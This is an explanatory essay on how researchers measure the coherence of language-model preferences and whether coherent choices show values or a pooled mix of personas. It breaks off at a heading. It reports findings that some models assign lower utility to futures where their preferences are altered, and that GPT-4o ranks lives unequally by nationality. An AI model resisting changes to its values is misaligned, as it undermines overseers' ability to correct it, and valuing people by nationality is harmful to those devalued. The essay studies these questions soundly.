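# What behavioral preference-coherence metrics can show about an evaluative standpoint

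## How coherence is measured and what a standpoint is

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These systems advise people and increasingly act for them, so researchers want to know whether they have anything like preferences. One method, which comes from economics and psychology, is to ask which of two things is better and repeat the question with other pairs. When the answers form a consistent ranking, researchers describe the preferences as coherent, and they use several statistics to measure the degree of coherence.

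Some researchers go further and take high coherence in the model's answers as a sign that it has its own system of values, and so a point of view. Whether this inference is sound depends partly on how the answers are collected and recorded, what each statistic measures, and what it takes to have a point of view.

### Putting the question to a model

The basic instrument is the forced pairwise choice, which gives the model two options and requires it to pick one. In *Utility Engineering*, which argues that coherent choices are evidence of emergent values, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The options ranged from receiving a kayak to a ten per cent fall in global poverty. Other experiments use the same format for different subjects. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict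 language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked which of two jokes is funnier. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered pairs of investment portfolios that differed in return and risk.

A single answer shows little, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software uses these to draw one token at random. Sampling temperature, a setting chosen by the user, controls how spread out the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often.

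Researchers repeat each question to account for randomness in the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues ran most of their prompts ten times each at a temperature of 1.0. Many models also tend to pick whichever option comes first, or a particular letter, so researchers ask each question with the options in both orders. Chawla and colleagues also replaced "A" and "B" with random labels and used four wordings, so each pair of items appeared under eight conditions, with several samples in each. An option's choice rate is its share of all these answers, which estimates the probability that the model picks it from that pair.

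Researchers can sometimes get the choice probability for a prompt without sampling. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled the options "1" and "2", took the probabilities that the model gave to those two tokens, and rescaled them to add up to one. This works only where the developer exposes the probabilities, which ruled out Claude, and only with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it captures the model's answer before any deliberation.

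Pooling the two presentation orders builds in an interpretation of the answers. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Pooling turns "always A" into an even split, which the utility model then treats as indifference. In support of this reading, Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted unseen answers better when they pooled the orders. This is good evidence that the options in such pairs are close together in the ranking. It is weaker evidence for an attitude of indifference, because a default to one letter when nothing else decides the answer would look the same. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, reasoning that a decision-maker's moral conclusion should not depend on the order of the options.

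One invented example illustrates all the statistics. A model compares three outcomes: global poverty falls by a tenth ("poverty"), biologists discover a new species ("species"), and you receive a kayak ("kayak"). The researcher shows the model each pair ten times in each order.

| Pair | Option named first is listed first | Option named first is listed second | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty over species | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.80 |
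| Species over kayak | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Poverty over kayak | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |

### Transitivity

Choices are transitive if a chooser who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. A failure of transitivity is a cycle, such as choosing the kayak over poverty, poverty over the species, and the species over the kayak. In the example, the majority answers contain no cycle, with poverty ranked first, the species second and the kayak last.

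A cycle rate need not be based on majorities, however. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes at random and computed the probability of a cycle. One natural way to do this is to imagine drawing a single answer for each of the three pairs. A cycle in one direction then has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.15, or 0.084, and a cycle in the other direction has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.85, or 0.051. The total is 13.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if each answer were a fair coin toss. So single answers can form cycles fairly often even when the majority ranking is perfectly orderly. The rate falls as the answers become more lopsided, to just under one per cent if the same ranking held with every choice rate at 0.99. A low cycle rate computed this way therefore partly reflects how orderly the preferences are and partly how consistently the model picks the same option in each pair.

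Stochastic transitivity applies the condition to the choice rates. The weak form requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The strong form also requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. The example meets both conditions, since the rate for poverty over kayak is 0.85 and the larger of the other two is 0.80. If the rate for poverty over kayak were 0.75, the weak condition would still hold, but the strong one would fail by 0.05. If it were 0.40, both conditions would fail and the majority choices would form a cycle.

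*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice in economics, explains the rationale for the strong form. Suppose that every option has a place on one scale and that choice rates depend only on the distance between places. The distance from poverty to the kayak is then at least as great as the distance from either one to the species, so the comparison between poverty and the kayak should be the most lopsided. A violation of the strong form therefore counts against a single scale with uniform noise, even where the majorities form no cycle. Confirming a violation takes a lot of data. With twenty answers, a rate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a shortfall of 0.05 could easily be luck. Chawla and colleagues therefore averaged the shortfalls over all triples and compared the result with simulated data from a single noisy scale.

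Wasson and colleagues tested whether a single ranking matched every choice at least half the time. They also ran a stricter test that measured firmness by requiring a match at least nine times in ten. The poverty–species–kayak choices pass the first test but fail the second.

### Utility fit

A utility is a number that represents how highly a chooser ranks an option. Choosers don't always make the same choice when given the same two options, so researchers use random utility models, in which each option's utility is drawn afresh for every choice and the option with the higher draw is chosen. Most of the work on language models uses one of two random utility models.

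The older one goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, and Mazeika and colleagues used a version of it. Each option's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference measured in standard deviations into a probability. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score θ and no variance of its own:

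P(A over B) = exp θ(A) / (exp θ(A) + exp θ(B)).

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Poverty beats the species at a rate of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and the species beats the kayak at a rate of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. Poverty should then beat the kayak at odds of 28 to 3, a rate of about 0.90. The table has 0.85, so no set of scores reproduces all three rates. The best-fitting scores are 1.96 for poverty, 0.73 for the species and 0 for the kayak, which give rates of 0.77, 0.67 and 0.88. With so few answers per pair, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

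Thurstone's model fits better. With means of 1.47, 0.56 and 0, and variances of 1, 0.15 and 1, it matches the three rates to within rounding. This is unsurprising, because the model has four adjustable numbers and only three rates to match, even after the zero point and the unit are fixed. A good fit is informative only when there are many more pairs than adjustable numbers. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form 124,750 possible pairs, and Thurstone's model has about a thousand adjustable numbers to fit them.

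Even so, the usual test is prediction. Researchers fit the scores to some of the pairs and check them on the rest, and the share of correct predictions is the held-out accuracy. In the example, Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the first two rows of the table predict a rate of 0.90 for the third, where the observed rate is 0.85. Mazeika and colleagues, like many others, reduced both figures to a winner before comparing them. Poverty wins in both, so the prediction counts as correct, as it would if the observed rate were 0.55. This kind of accuracy shows that the scores put the options in the correct order, but very little about the distances between them. It also overlaps heavily with transitivity. If poverty beats the species and the species beats the kayak, any model with one number per option has to predict that poverty beats the kayak, and that prediction is wrong exactly when the majorities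 form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues treat strong stochastic transitivity as a property of all random utility models. This is correct for the models they have in mind, where the noise has the same distribution for every option, but not for Thurstone's model with unequal variances. That model guarantees only weak stochastic transitivity, because an option with the highest mean but a very variable utility can beat a lower-ranked option less reliably than a steady second-best does. Thurstonian utilities could therefore fit a model's choices well even if those choices fail the strong test.

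### Asking again

Test-retest agreement is how often a repeated question gets the same answer. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which put value conflicts to eight models, repeated a subset of its scenarios after three to four weeks and measured the share of choices that matched. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, asked about the same pair ten times at temperature zero and required 95 per cent consistency. It also fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each of five runs and required the rankings to correlate at more than 0.80 on average.

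Single answers can agree less often than the rankings built from them. If a model gives one of two answers with probability p, its answers to two independent askings agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For rates of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85 this gives 0.68, 0.58 and 0.745, so about a third of the answers would change on a second asking, although the majority ranking might well stay the same. Personality questionnaires show a similar gap. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models given the same item twice gave exactly the same response 70.5 per cent of the time, while their average scores over 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915 between the two occasions.

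Pooled rates can also hide where answers are unstable. The 0.80 for poverty over species combines ten answers out of ten in one order with six out of ten in the other. Someone who repeated the question only in the first order would find near-perfect agreement and miss that agreement in the second is little better than chance. Answers can agree closely when an identical prompt is repeated and still be very sensitive to wording, so *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* reports consistency across different framings separately.

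### What the representation theorem proves

Talk of utility rests on a classical theorem in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other. A utility function represents preferences if it assigns numbers to the options so that one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the chooser ranks it at least as high.

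The proof assigns each option a number equal to the count of options, itself included, that it ranks at least as high as. The kayak gets 1, the species 2 and poverty 3. If A ranks at least as high as B, then by transitivity it also ranks at least as high as everything B does, so its count cannot be smaller. If A does not rank at least as high as B, then by completeness B ranks strictly above A, and B's count is larger because it includes everything in A's count as well as B itself. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 100 would represent the same preferences just as well. Giving the gaps a meaning requires further axioms and further information, usually choices between gambles.

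The design of these experiments nearly guarantees one of the two conditions, completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are nothing more than choice behaviour, as in the economists' theory of revealed preference, then completeness holds automatically whenever the chooser must choose. A model told to reply with only "A" or "B" has no permitted way to answer that a new species and a kayak are incomparable. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better, which explains the choice. On that reading, a model may give a forced answer without having made such a judgment.

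The theorem is about representation, and its premises concern only the pattern of preferences, so it applies to any process that yields the pattern. Philosophers disagree about whether the numbers also describe something in the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, discussing a stronger theorem about choice under uncertainty, allows that an agent might satisfy all the axioms while its preferences had little to do with its actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might match its psychology better. It also suggests that inference to the best explanation still favours taking the utilities at face value. Meacham and Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems cannot characterize an agent's utilities at all. Either way, inferring real values from coherent choices requires a premise about what best explains the choices, and that premise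 is not part of the theorem.

### What a standpoint is

Here, an evaluative standpoint is the set of valuing attitudes or judgments that belong to one valuer, and from which particular things count as good, bad or a reason for action. The idea comes from moral philosophy. Sharon Street, a constructivist (someone who holds that truths about reasons depend on the attitudes of valuers), describes the practical point of view as that of any creature who takes some things to be better or worse than others, or to call for a response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* adds that a standpoint is a system of such attitudes, including desires and commitments, that fit together in a certain way. A ranking of outcomes could be part of a standpoint or follow from one. A unified valuer is a single bearer of an evaluative standpoint, as opposed to several bearers whose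 choices someone has pooled.

### Three questions that the statistics run together

Reports of coherent preferences tend to answer three questions at once: whether the choices are ordered, whether the order belongs to one chooser, and whether that chooser values anything. The word "preference" makes these questions easy to conflate because it can mean a pattern in choices or an attitude behind them.

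Cycle rates, stochastic transitivity and utility fit can directly establish whether a ranking describes the choices, at least for the options, wordings and temperature that the researcher used. Test-retest agreement shows whether the answers stay the same when the questions are repeated.

It is harder to tell whether the choices come from one chooser, because a group of people with different rankings could produce the same rates as those in the table. In one such group of a hundred, 55 people rank the outcomes poverty, species, kayak; 20 rank them poverty, kayak, species; and 10 rank them species, poverty, kayak. The other 15 divide evenly among the three rankings that put the kayak above poverty. If a different person, picked at random, answers each question, poverty beats the species 80 per cent of the time, the species beats the kayak 70 per cent of the time, and poverty beats the kayak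 85 per cent of the time. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even though no single person made all the choices.

This can actually happen in language models, because one model can speak as many characters. A persona is a character whose likely words the model produces. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the helpful Assistant of a chat product as one such character, which developers bring out and refine after the model has learned to simulate many others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more exactly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Most choice experiments test the Assistant, often by specifying no character in the prompt. This seems to be a fair way to reach it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared utilities from the model Gemma-3-27B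 with no persona prompt and with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the two sets correlated at 0.975. The comparison doesn't show whether the Assistant is one chooser or a blend of several.

Finally, even if there is an order and one chooser produced it, it may not be an order of value. Alongside jokes and moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues asked their models which of two American cities has the larger population. A model that knew the census figures would answer with no cycles, its choices would fit a utility function, and it would give the same answers next month. Nobody would conclude that it prefers Houston to Boise, because the question is about size. When researchers ask which state of the world the model would prefer, they get answers in the same format and apply the same formulas, and they cannot tell from the choice rates alone whether the model is reporting what it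 values or predicting which answer people would expect.

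## The view that coherent choices reveal a system of values

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have acquired values of their own, contrary to the common assumption that a model's stated preferences are random or, at most, echo biases in its training text. The Center for AI Safety, where most of them work, put this more bluntly in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, which described models as ranking outcomes systematically and optimising for values they have learned.

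The argument is an inference to the best explanation. Opinions that a model picked up piecemeal from millions of authors should conflict across comparisons of hundreds of unrelated things, such as a horse, a carbon tax and a job as a fry cook. If the comparisons instead fit a single scale, and that scale also predicts how the model treats gambles, how it answers open questions and what happens inside the network, then a value system that the model consults would explain all of these results together.

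### Ranking five hundred outcomes

The main experiment covered 500 short descriptions of outcomes and 23 models, 18 of them open-source and five proprietary. Asking about every possible pair twenty times would have been expensive, so Mazeika and colleagues used active learning, in which earlier answers determine the next questions. They started with a random set of pairs in which each outcome was compared with two others, and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and variance for every outcome. They then chose up to 500 pairs whose estimated means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, asked about those pairs, refitted the model and repeated the process. This took 8,965 pairs, about seven per cent of the total, and roughly 179,000 answers per model. They tested the fitted utilities on other randomly drawn pairs.

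Fit improved with capability, as measured by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The correlation between MMLU score and held-out accuracy was 0.76. More capable models also gave more lopsided answers and produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below one per cent.

The February 2025 preprint had no baseline for the fit. The version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, added one by fitting utilities to a chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random. The cycle figures in the table are converted from logarithms.

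| | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Probability of a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

The random chooser scores above 50 per cent in the first row because twenty coin tosses rarely split ten and ten. Its cycle rate is harder to explain. Independent coin tosses should give 25 per cent, so the published rates may come from a small sample or a slightly different calculation. GPT-4o's rate is also higher than the one per cent claimed for the largest models. But these discrepancies are small compared with the gap between the columns, which shows that GPT-4o's answers clearly have an order.

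An accuracy of 92 per cent is less demanding than it sounds. The outcomes range from an asteroid strike to half a million dollars, so many random pairs are easy to rank, and the errors probably cluster among the close ones. Random choice is also the weakest baseline. Beating it rules out noise, but any systematic way of answering would beat it too, and more capable models tend to answer more consistently on most subjects.

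Mazeika and colleagues also take the growing lopsidedness as a sign of completeness. This doesn't follow from their own definition, which counts indifference as a way of comparing two outcomes. A chooser who was indifferent between the two outcomes in every pair would have complete preferences and an average share close to 50 per cent.

### Gambles, causes and open questions

The case gets stronger when the utilities predict something other than more pairwise choices. Thurstone's model infers the distances between options from how reliably a language model picks one over another, and gambles provide a separate check on those distances. In the earlier example, the fitted means were 1.47 for the fall in poverty, 0.56 for the new species and 0 for the kayak. An even chance of the fall in poverty or the kayak is therefore worth 0.735 to a chooser who maximises expected utility, who should value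 it slightly more than the new species. Another chooser could rank the three outcomes in the same order and still prefer the new species to the gamble.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for gambles directly from choices and compared them with the probability-weighted averages of the outcomes' utilities. The error was smaller in models with higher exam scores (a correlation of −0.87). The trend was weaker (−0.68) for events whose probabilities the model had to supply itself. For instance, GPT-4o's utility for a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 should roughly equal the average of its utilities for each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by the chances it assigns them. These results are impressive because preferences can be transitive even if reliability of choice and attitude to risk imply different distances between utilities. But some error remained in every model, and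 a model trained on many textbooks might apply the expected-value rule to a question that looks like an exercise.

The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They used twenty scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either earns a higher salary or burns out and leaves. If a model values hard work for what it leads to, its utility for each starting state should reflect its utilities for the endings and the chances of reaching them. More capable models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers swapped in unrealistic chances, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the fit was much worse, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones. The models' rankings therefore seem to reflect realistic beliefs about cause and effect, as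 one would expect if their values and beliefs work together.

Mazeika and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity using linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of that activity. They trained the probes to estimate the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activity that occurred while the model read that outcome alone. The probes did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but on one with 70 billion they predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. Information about an outcome's rank is therefore present before the model compares it with another. This is an advance on choice data, although a probe can detect information that the network never uses in choosing.

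Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their own top-ranked option just over 60 per cent of the time. This would be far above chance if each question had many options, but the paper does not say how many there were. The answers are also only statements about what the model would do in a hypothetical situation.

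An attempt to change the ranking provides further evidence for the link. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens with census-based profiles and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's votes on pairwise questions. On questions outside the training set, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its open answers still matched its top-ranked option 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent before training. This is some evidence that forced choices and open answers have a common source, though at these rates the link is loose both before and after training.

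### Are the values the model's own?

One objection is that the model only repeats what it has read. Mazeika and colleagues report a finding that supports this objection. The utilities of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. But they reply that utilities have far more structure than a simple bias does. A defender could add that the origin of a ranking doesn't settle whether it belongs to the model, since people also get most of their values from others and we still consider those values their own.

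Their most widely discussed finding also sits badly with simple repetition. They asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for that country. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate. By this calculation GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Few authors state such a rate, and the model may well deny holding one when asked directly. On this view, the rate is a value that only shows up when someone puts many choices together.

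Some of the other structure in the models' choices looks more like imitation. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, and found that more capable models discount the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. Hyperbolic discounters are less patient about delays in the near future than in the distant future. They might prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, but a year later take the $1,000 immediately rather than wait another month for $1,100. Economists usually count this as an inconsistency. Because people show the same stable pattern, it is better evidence that the models learned from people than that their values are coherent.

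Models' reported attitudes towards their own preferences are closer to what one would expect from something that has values. Mazeika and colleagues gave models descriptions of futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models tended to assign lower utility to such a future when the two outcomes currently differed more in utility. This fits the view well, because a creature that cares about something has a reason to want to keep caring about it. However, the researchers say the result doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

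### Changing how the question looks

A ranking that depended on incidental wording would be poor evidence of a system of values. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by eliciting utilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini again with the questions in seven languages, including Arabic and Korean. They also changed capitals, punctuation and spacing, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue". They correlated the mean utilities from each pair of versions and report high correlations throughout. If the ranking came from accidental associations between English words, translating the questions into Korean should have disrupted it.

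They also put the preference question at the end of long software repair records, including code and a proposed fix, and the correlations stayed high. GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes changed little over ten successive stages of such a record, with trend lines sloping between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per stage, the steepest would add up to about 0.6 by the end, a noticeable shift on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3.

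Two sets of utilities can also be highly correlated and still rank a fair number of pairs in opposite orders. If both sets follow a bell curve, roughly one pair in ten is reversed at a correlation of 0.95, and about one in seven at 0.90. The checks are therefore strong evidence that the broad ranking survives changes in presentation, but weaker evidence for any particular close comparison, such as an exchange rate between two countries.

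Nearly all of these variations change the language or context of the question but keep the default Assistant as the speaker. The ranking did change when the prompt told the model to answer as a particular politician. In a separate check, varying the sampling temperature changed the mean utilities very little.

### What "always A" means

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o gives the same letter whichever option is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o tends to default to "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "B". Averaging the results from both orders improves the fit, and they consider this strong evidence that models have learned to express indifference by giving a particular letter.

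The trouble is that averaging would improve the fit under a much duller explanation. Suppose the model has some preference for the cash, of strength d, and a separate pull towards the letter A, of strength b. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the tendency to choose the cash is

d + b when the cash is option A,
d − b when the cash is option B.

The average of the two choice rates is above one half exactly when d is positive, however large b is. A researcher who uses only one order will get the preference backwards whenever the pull towards the letter is stronger than an opposing preference. Using both orders corrects this mistake, so the utilities fit better for a reason that does not involve indifference.

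The difference matters when the pull is strong. If d is 1 and b is 5, the model chooses the cash 99.8 per cent of the time when it is option A and 1.8 per cent of the time when it is option B. In an experiment with twenty answers, ten in each order, the model will choose "A" every time in about four runs out of five. On average it chooses the cash 51 per cent of the time, which looks like indifference. Without the pull towards the letter, the same model would choose the cash 73 per cent of the time.

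GPT-4o's choice of the car over $1,000, and of $10,000 over the car, fits this explanation just as well, because a large enough difference in value will outweigh any fixed pull. It also fits a third possibility, that the model can't compare a car with a middling sum of money and answers "A" by default. Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomparability by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,050 over the car. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $8,000, indifference would be a poor description of its attitude, but the example includes only three amounts, so we can't tell how wide that range is.

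Where developers expose token probabilities, researchers could use them to check whether a model that picks the same letter in both orders still prefers one option. Half the difference between the log-odds of "A" in the two orders is d, and a value clearly different from zero would count against indifference. Until someone does this, averaging is best seen as a sensible correction for order effects. The ranking of distant options holds under any of the three explanations, but there is not yet much evidence that models have a settled attitude of indifference towards close ones.

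### Why a good fit might be enough

Mazeika and colleagues ended their preprint by claiming that the results suggest "genuine internal utilities". In the published version they dropped the word "genuine" and added a section on limitations. They also added a bolder claim that their work is the first to establish that language models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense". Having meaningful values in that sense may only mean making choices that a utility function can represent. Concluding from such choices that a model values anything requires a theory of what it is to have preferences.

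The most helpful theory for this purpose is interpretationism, which Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett defended in different forms. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical study of whether AI systems can have wellbeing, summarises it as the view that to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that can suitably be interpreted as rational in light of them. Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs and desires. The interpreter should look for ones that make sense of what Karl does and that someone with his history could reasonably have.

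In Davidson's later work, an interpreter's basic evidence is that a person would prefer one sentence to be true rather than another. Davidson hoped to recover the person's beliefs, desires and meanings together from a pattern of such preferences. Experiments on language models elicit almost exactly this kind of preference when they force a choice between two descriptions of the world.

For someone who identifies preferences with particular inner states, a good utility fit is evidence of preferences, but it can mislead. Interpretationists hold that having a set of preferences just is being best explained by them, so no hidden further fact could make a perfect interpretation false. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models and point out that it requires neither consciousness nor any particular inner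 mechanism. On such a theory, the probe results can add support for attributing preferences to a model but are not required.

Recent versions of this view define the best interpretation more exactly. According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman require a theory of a model's beliefs and desires to score best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. Utility models do well by this standard. GPT-4o's utilities correctly predict its choices in 92 per cent of held-out pairs, give a definite probability for each pair, and compress 124,750 comparisons into a thousand numbers.

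David Chalmers offers a more cautious version of this idea in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but only stipulates this as the meaning of a new word and takes no stand on whether it is a correct theory of belief. Researchers who doubt interpretationism can therefore still say that GPT-4o quasi-prefers $10,000 to a car. Whether a quasi-preference is a preference depends on whether interpretationism is true, which further choice data will not settle.

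### What interpretationists need besides choices

Even if interpretationism is true, the best interpretation has to cover much more than answers of "A" or "B", including the chooser's beliefs, because a choice depends on what the chooser thinks is true as well as on what it wants. Among their limitations, Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that believes doctors have already cured cancer. It may assign little utility to the news that cancer has been cured, and someone who saw only the ranking might conclude that it doesn't care about cancer. The tests with gambles and with Bob's promotion bring in beliefs to some extent, by varying or assuming the chances of different results, but the main ranking of 500 outcomes doesn't specify what each model believes about the world.

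An interpreter who attributes beliefs to the model can explain the same answers in more than one way. A model might rank American cities by population because it has beliefs about their size and wants to answer correctly. Similarly, it might rank outcomes because it has beliefs about which ones people would call better and wants to give a suitable answer. An interpretationist who accepted this explanation would still attribute a desire to the model, but the desire would be to answer well, and the 500 utilities would describe the model's beliefs about other people. Comparing the model with a random chooser cannot show which interpretation is correct.

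Evidence of how a model acts would help to decide whether its coherent choices reveal values. *AI Wellbeing* discusses language agents, which combine a language model with memory and the ability to plan. In its example, agents in a simulated town organise a Valentine's Day party, and their behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning that goal. Ranking a kayak above or below a new species explains no comparable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* likewise treats dispositions to act as one of two things to look for, alongside internal representations. The museum question comes slightly closer to testing action, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models did not adjust the quality of their work to obtain outcomes that matched their stated preferences.

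The interpretation should also hold across a wide range of circumstances. Claude's preferences show some of this breadth. In a welfare assessment quoted by Daily Nous (2025), Claude's developer, Anthropic, found across several kinds of experiment that Claude avoided activities that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical interactions. An interpretationist should look for this kind of agreement between methods, but should also account for cases where a model's choices and statements conflict. If GPT-4o's choices imply that it values some nationalities above others, and it sincerely denies this when asked, the interpretation should explain both the choices and the denial.

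It is also unclear whose behaviour the interpretation covers. Chalmers argues that people talk to quasi-agents bound to particular threads of conversation, not to the abstract model behind them all. The researchers sampled the model's answers independently, so on this account the 179,000 answers come from a very large number of short-lived quasi-agents. An interpretationist can reply that each quasi-agent's dispositions to answer are what matter. If every thread would have given nearly the same answers to all the other questions, each one has the whole ranking, just as a person has preferences that nobody ever asks about. This reply depends on the threads being alike, which the researchers assume when they use the Thurstone model to combine the answers into one set of utilities.

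## The view that the choices come from many orderings or personas

Combining answers from thousands of short conversations into one set of utilities is harmless if every conversation would have produced much the same ranking. If the rankings differ, the utilities describe a group, and a group can have preferences that none of its members share. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic example in 1785. One voter ranks three candidates X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority choices form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

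The cycle depends on how evenly the choices are split among the three rankings. Suppose the first ranking settles 60 per cent of the choices and the other two settle 20 per cent each. X beats Y 80 per cent of the time, because the first and third rankings put X higher. Y also beats Z 80 per cent of the time, because the first and second rankings put Y higher. X beats Z only 60 per cent of the time, because only the first ranking puts X higher. The majority choices then give the order X, Y, Z without a cycle, and a utility function can match the winner of every pair, so these two tests would not distinguish the group from one noisy chooser.

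These rates look more suspicious. X and Z are at opposite ends of the majority ranking, so their comparison should be the most lopsided, but it is the closest of the three, and strong stochastic transitivity fails by 0.20. Unequal variances in Thurstone's model allow some failures of the strong condition, but they cannot push the X–Z rate below both of the others. Other groups, including the hundred people who could have produced the poverty–species–kayak rates, do not produce this pattern.

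Researchers have made two different claims about language models. The first, a statistical claim, is that a model's choice rates look as though they come from a mixture of orderings, meaning a set of transitive rankings from which one is drawn at random to settle each choice. The second is that a model can speak as many personas, each with its own values. Either claim could be true without the other. A single persona might switch between two rankings, like someone who judges some dilemmas by who is most vulnerable and others by who broke the law. Two personas might also share the same ranking, in which case pooling their answers would not add a second ranking to the data.

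### Testing for a single scale

Chawla and colleagues defend the statistical claim. Models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and developers then train them on feedback from many annotators, who may judge the same comparison by different standards. Chawla and colleagues therefore picture a model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives that jointly produce each answer.

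They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs from each of four sets of 50 items. It chose the funnier joke, the person in the path of a runaway car who should be sacrificed, the American city with more people, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

The researchers first tested strong stochastic transitivity. They sorted the items by their average win rate against all the others, then averaged the shortfalls from the strong condition over every triple in that order. To see how much shortfall chance alone would produce, they fitted a curve that predicts the choice rate from the gap between two items' average win rates, requiring only that the curve never fall as the gap grows. They then simulated a thousand sets of answers from it.

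The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. The excess remained for all 28 combinations of model and task when the researchers kept the wording and presentation order fixed, so pooling over wordings or orders did not cause it. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

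The excess varied widely. Its median across wordings and orders was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car, but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many answers, a test can reject a single scale even when it is very nearly right. The simulation also assumes that noise affects every item alike, and it uses average win rates to approximate the hidden scores. So the results are good evidence that a single scale with equal noise on every item doesn't quite fit, and for some models and tasks it fits badly.

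### Counting the rankings

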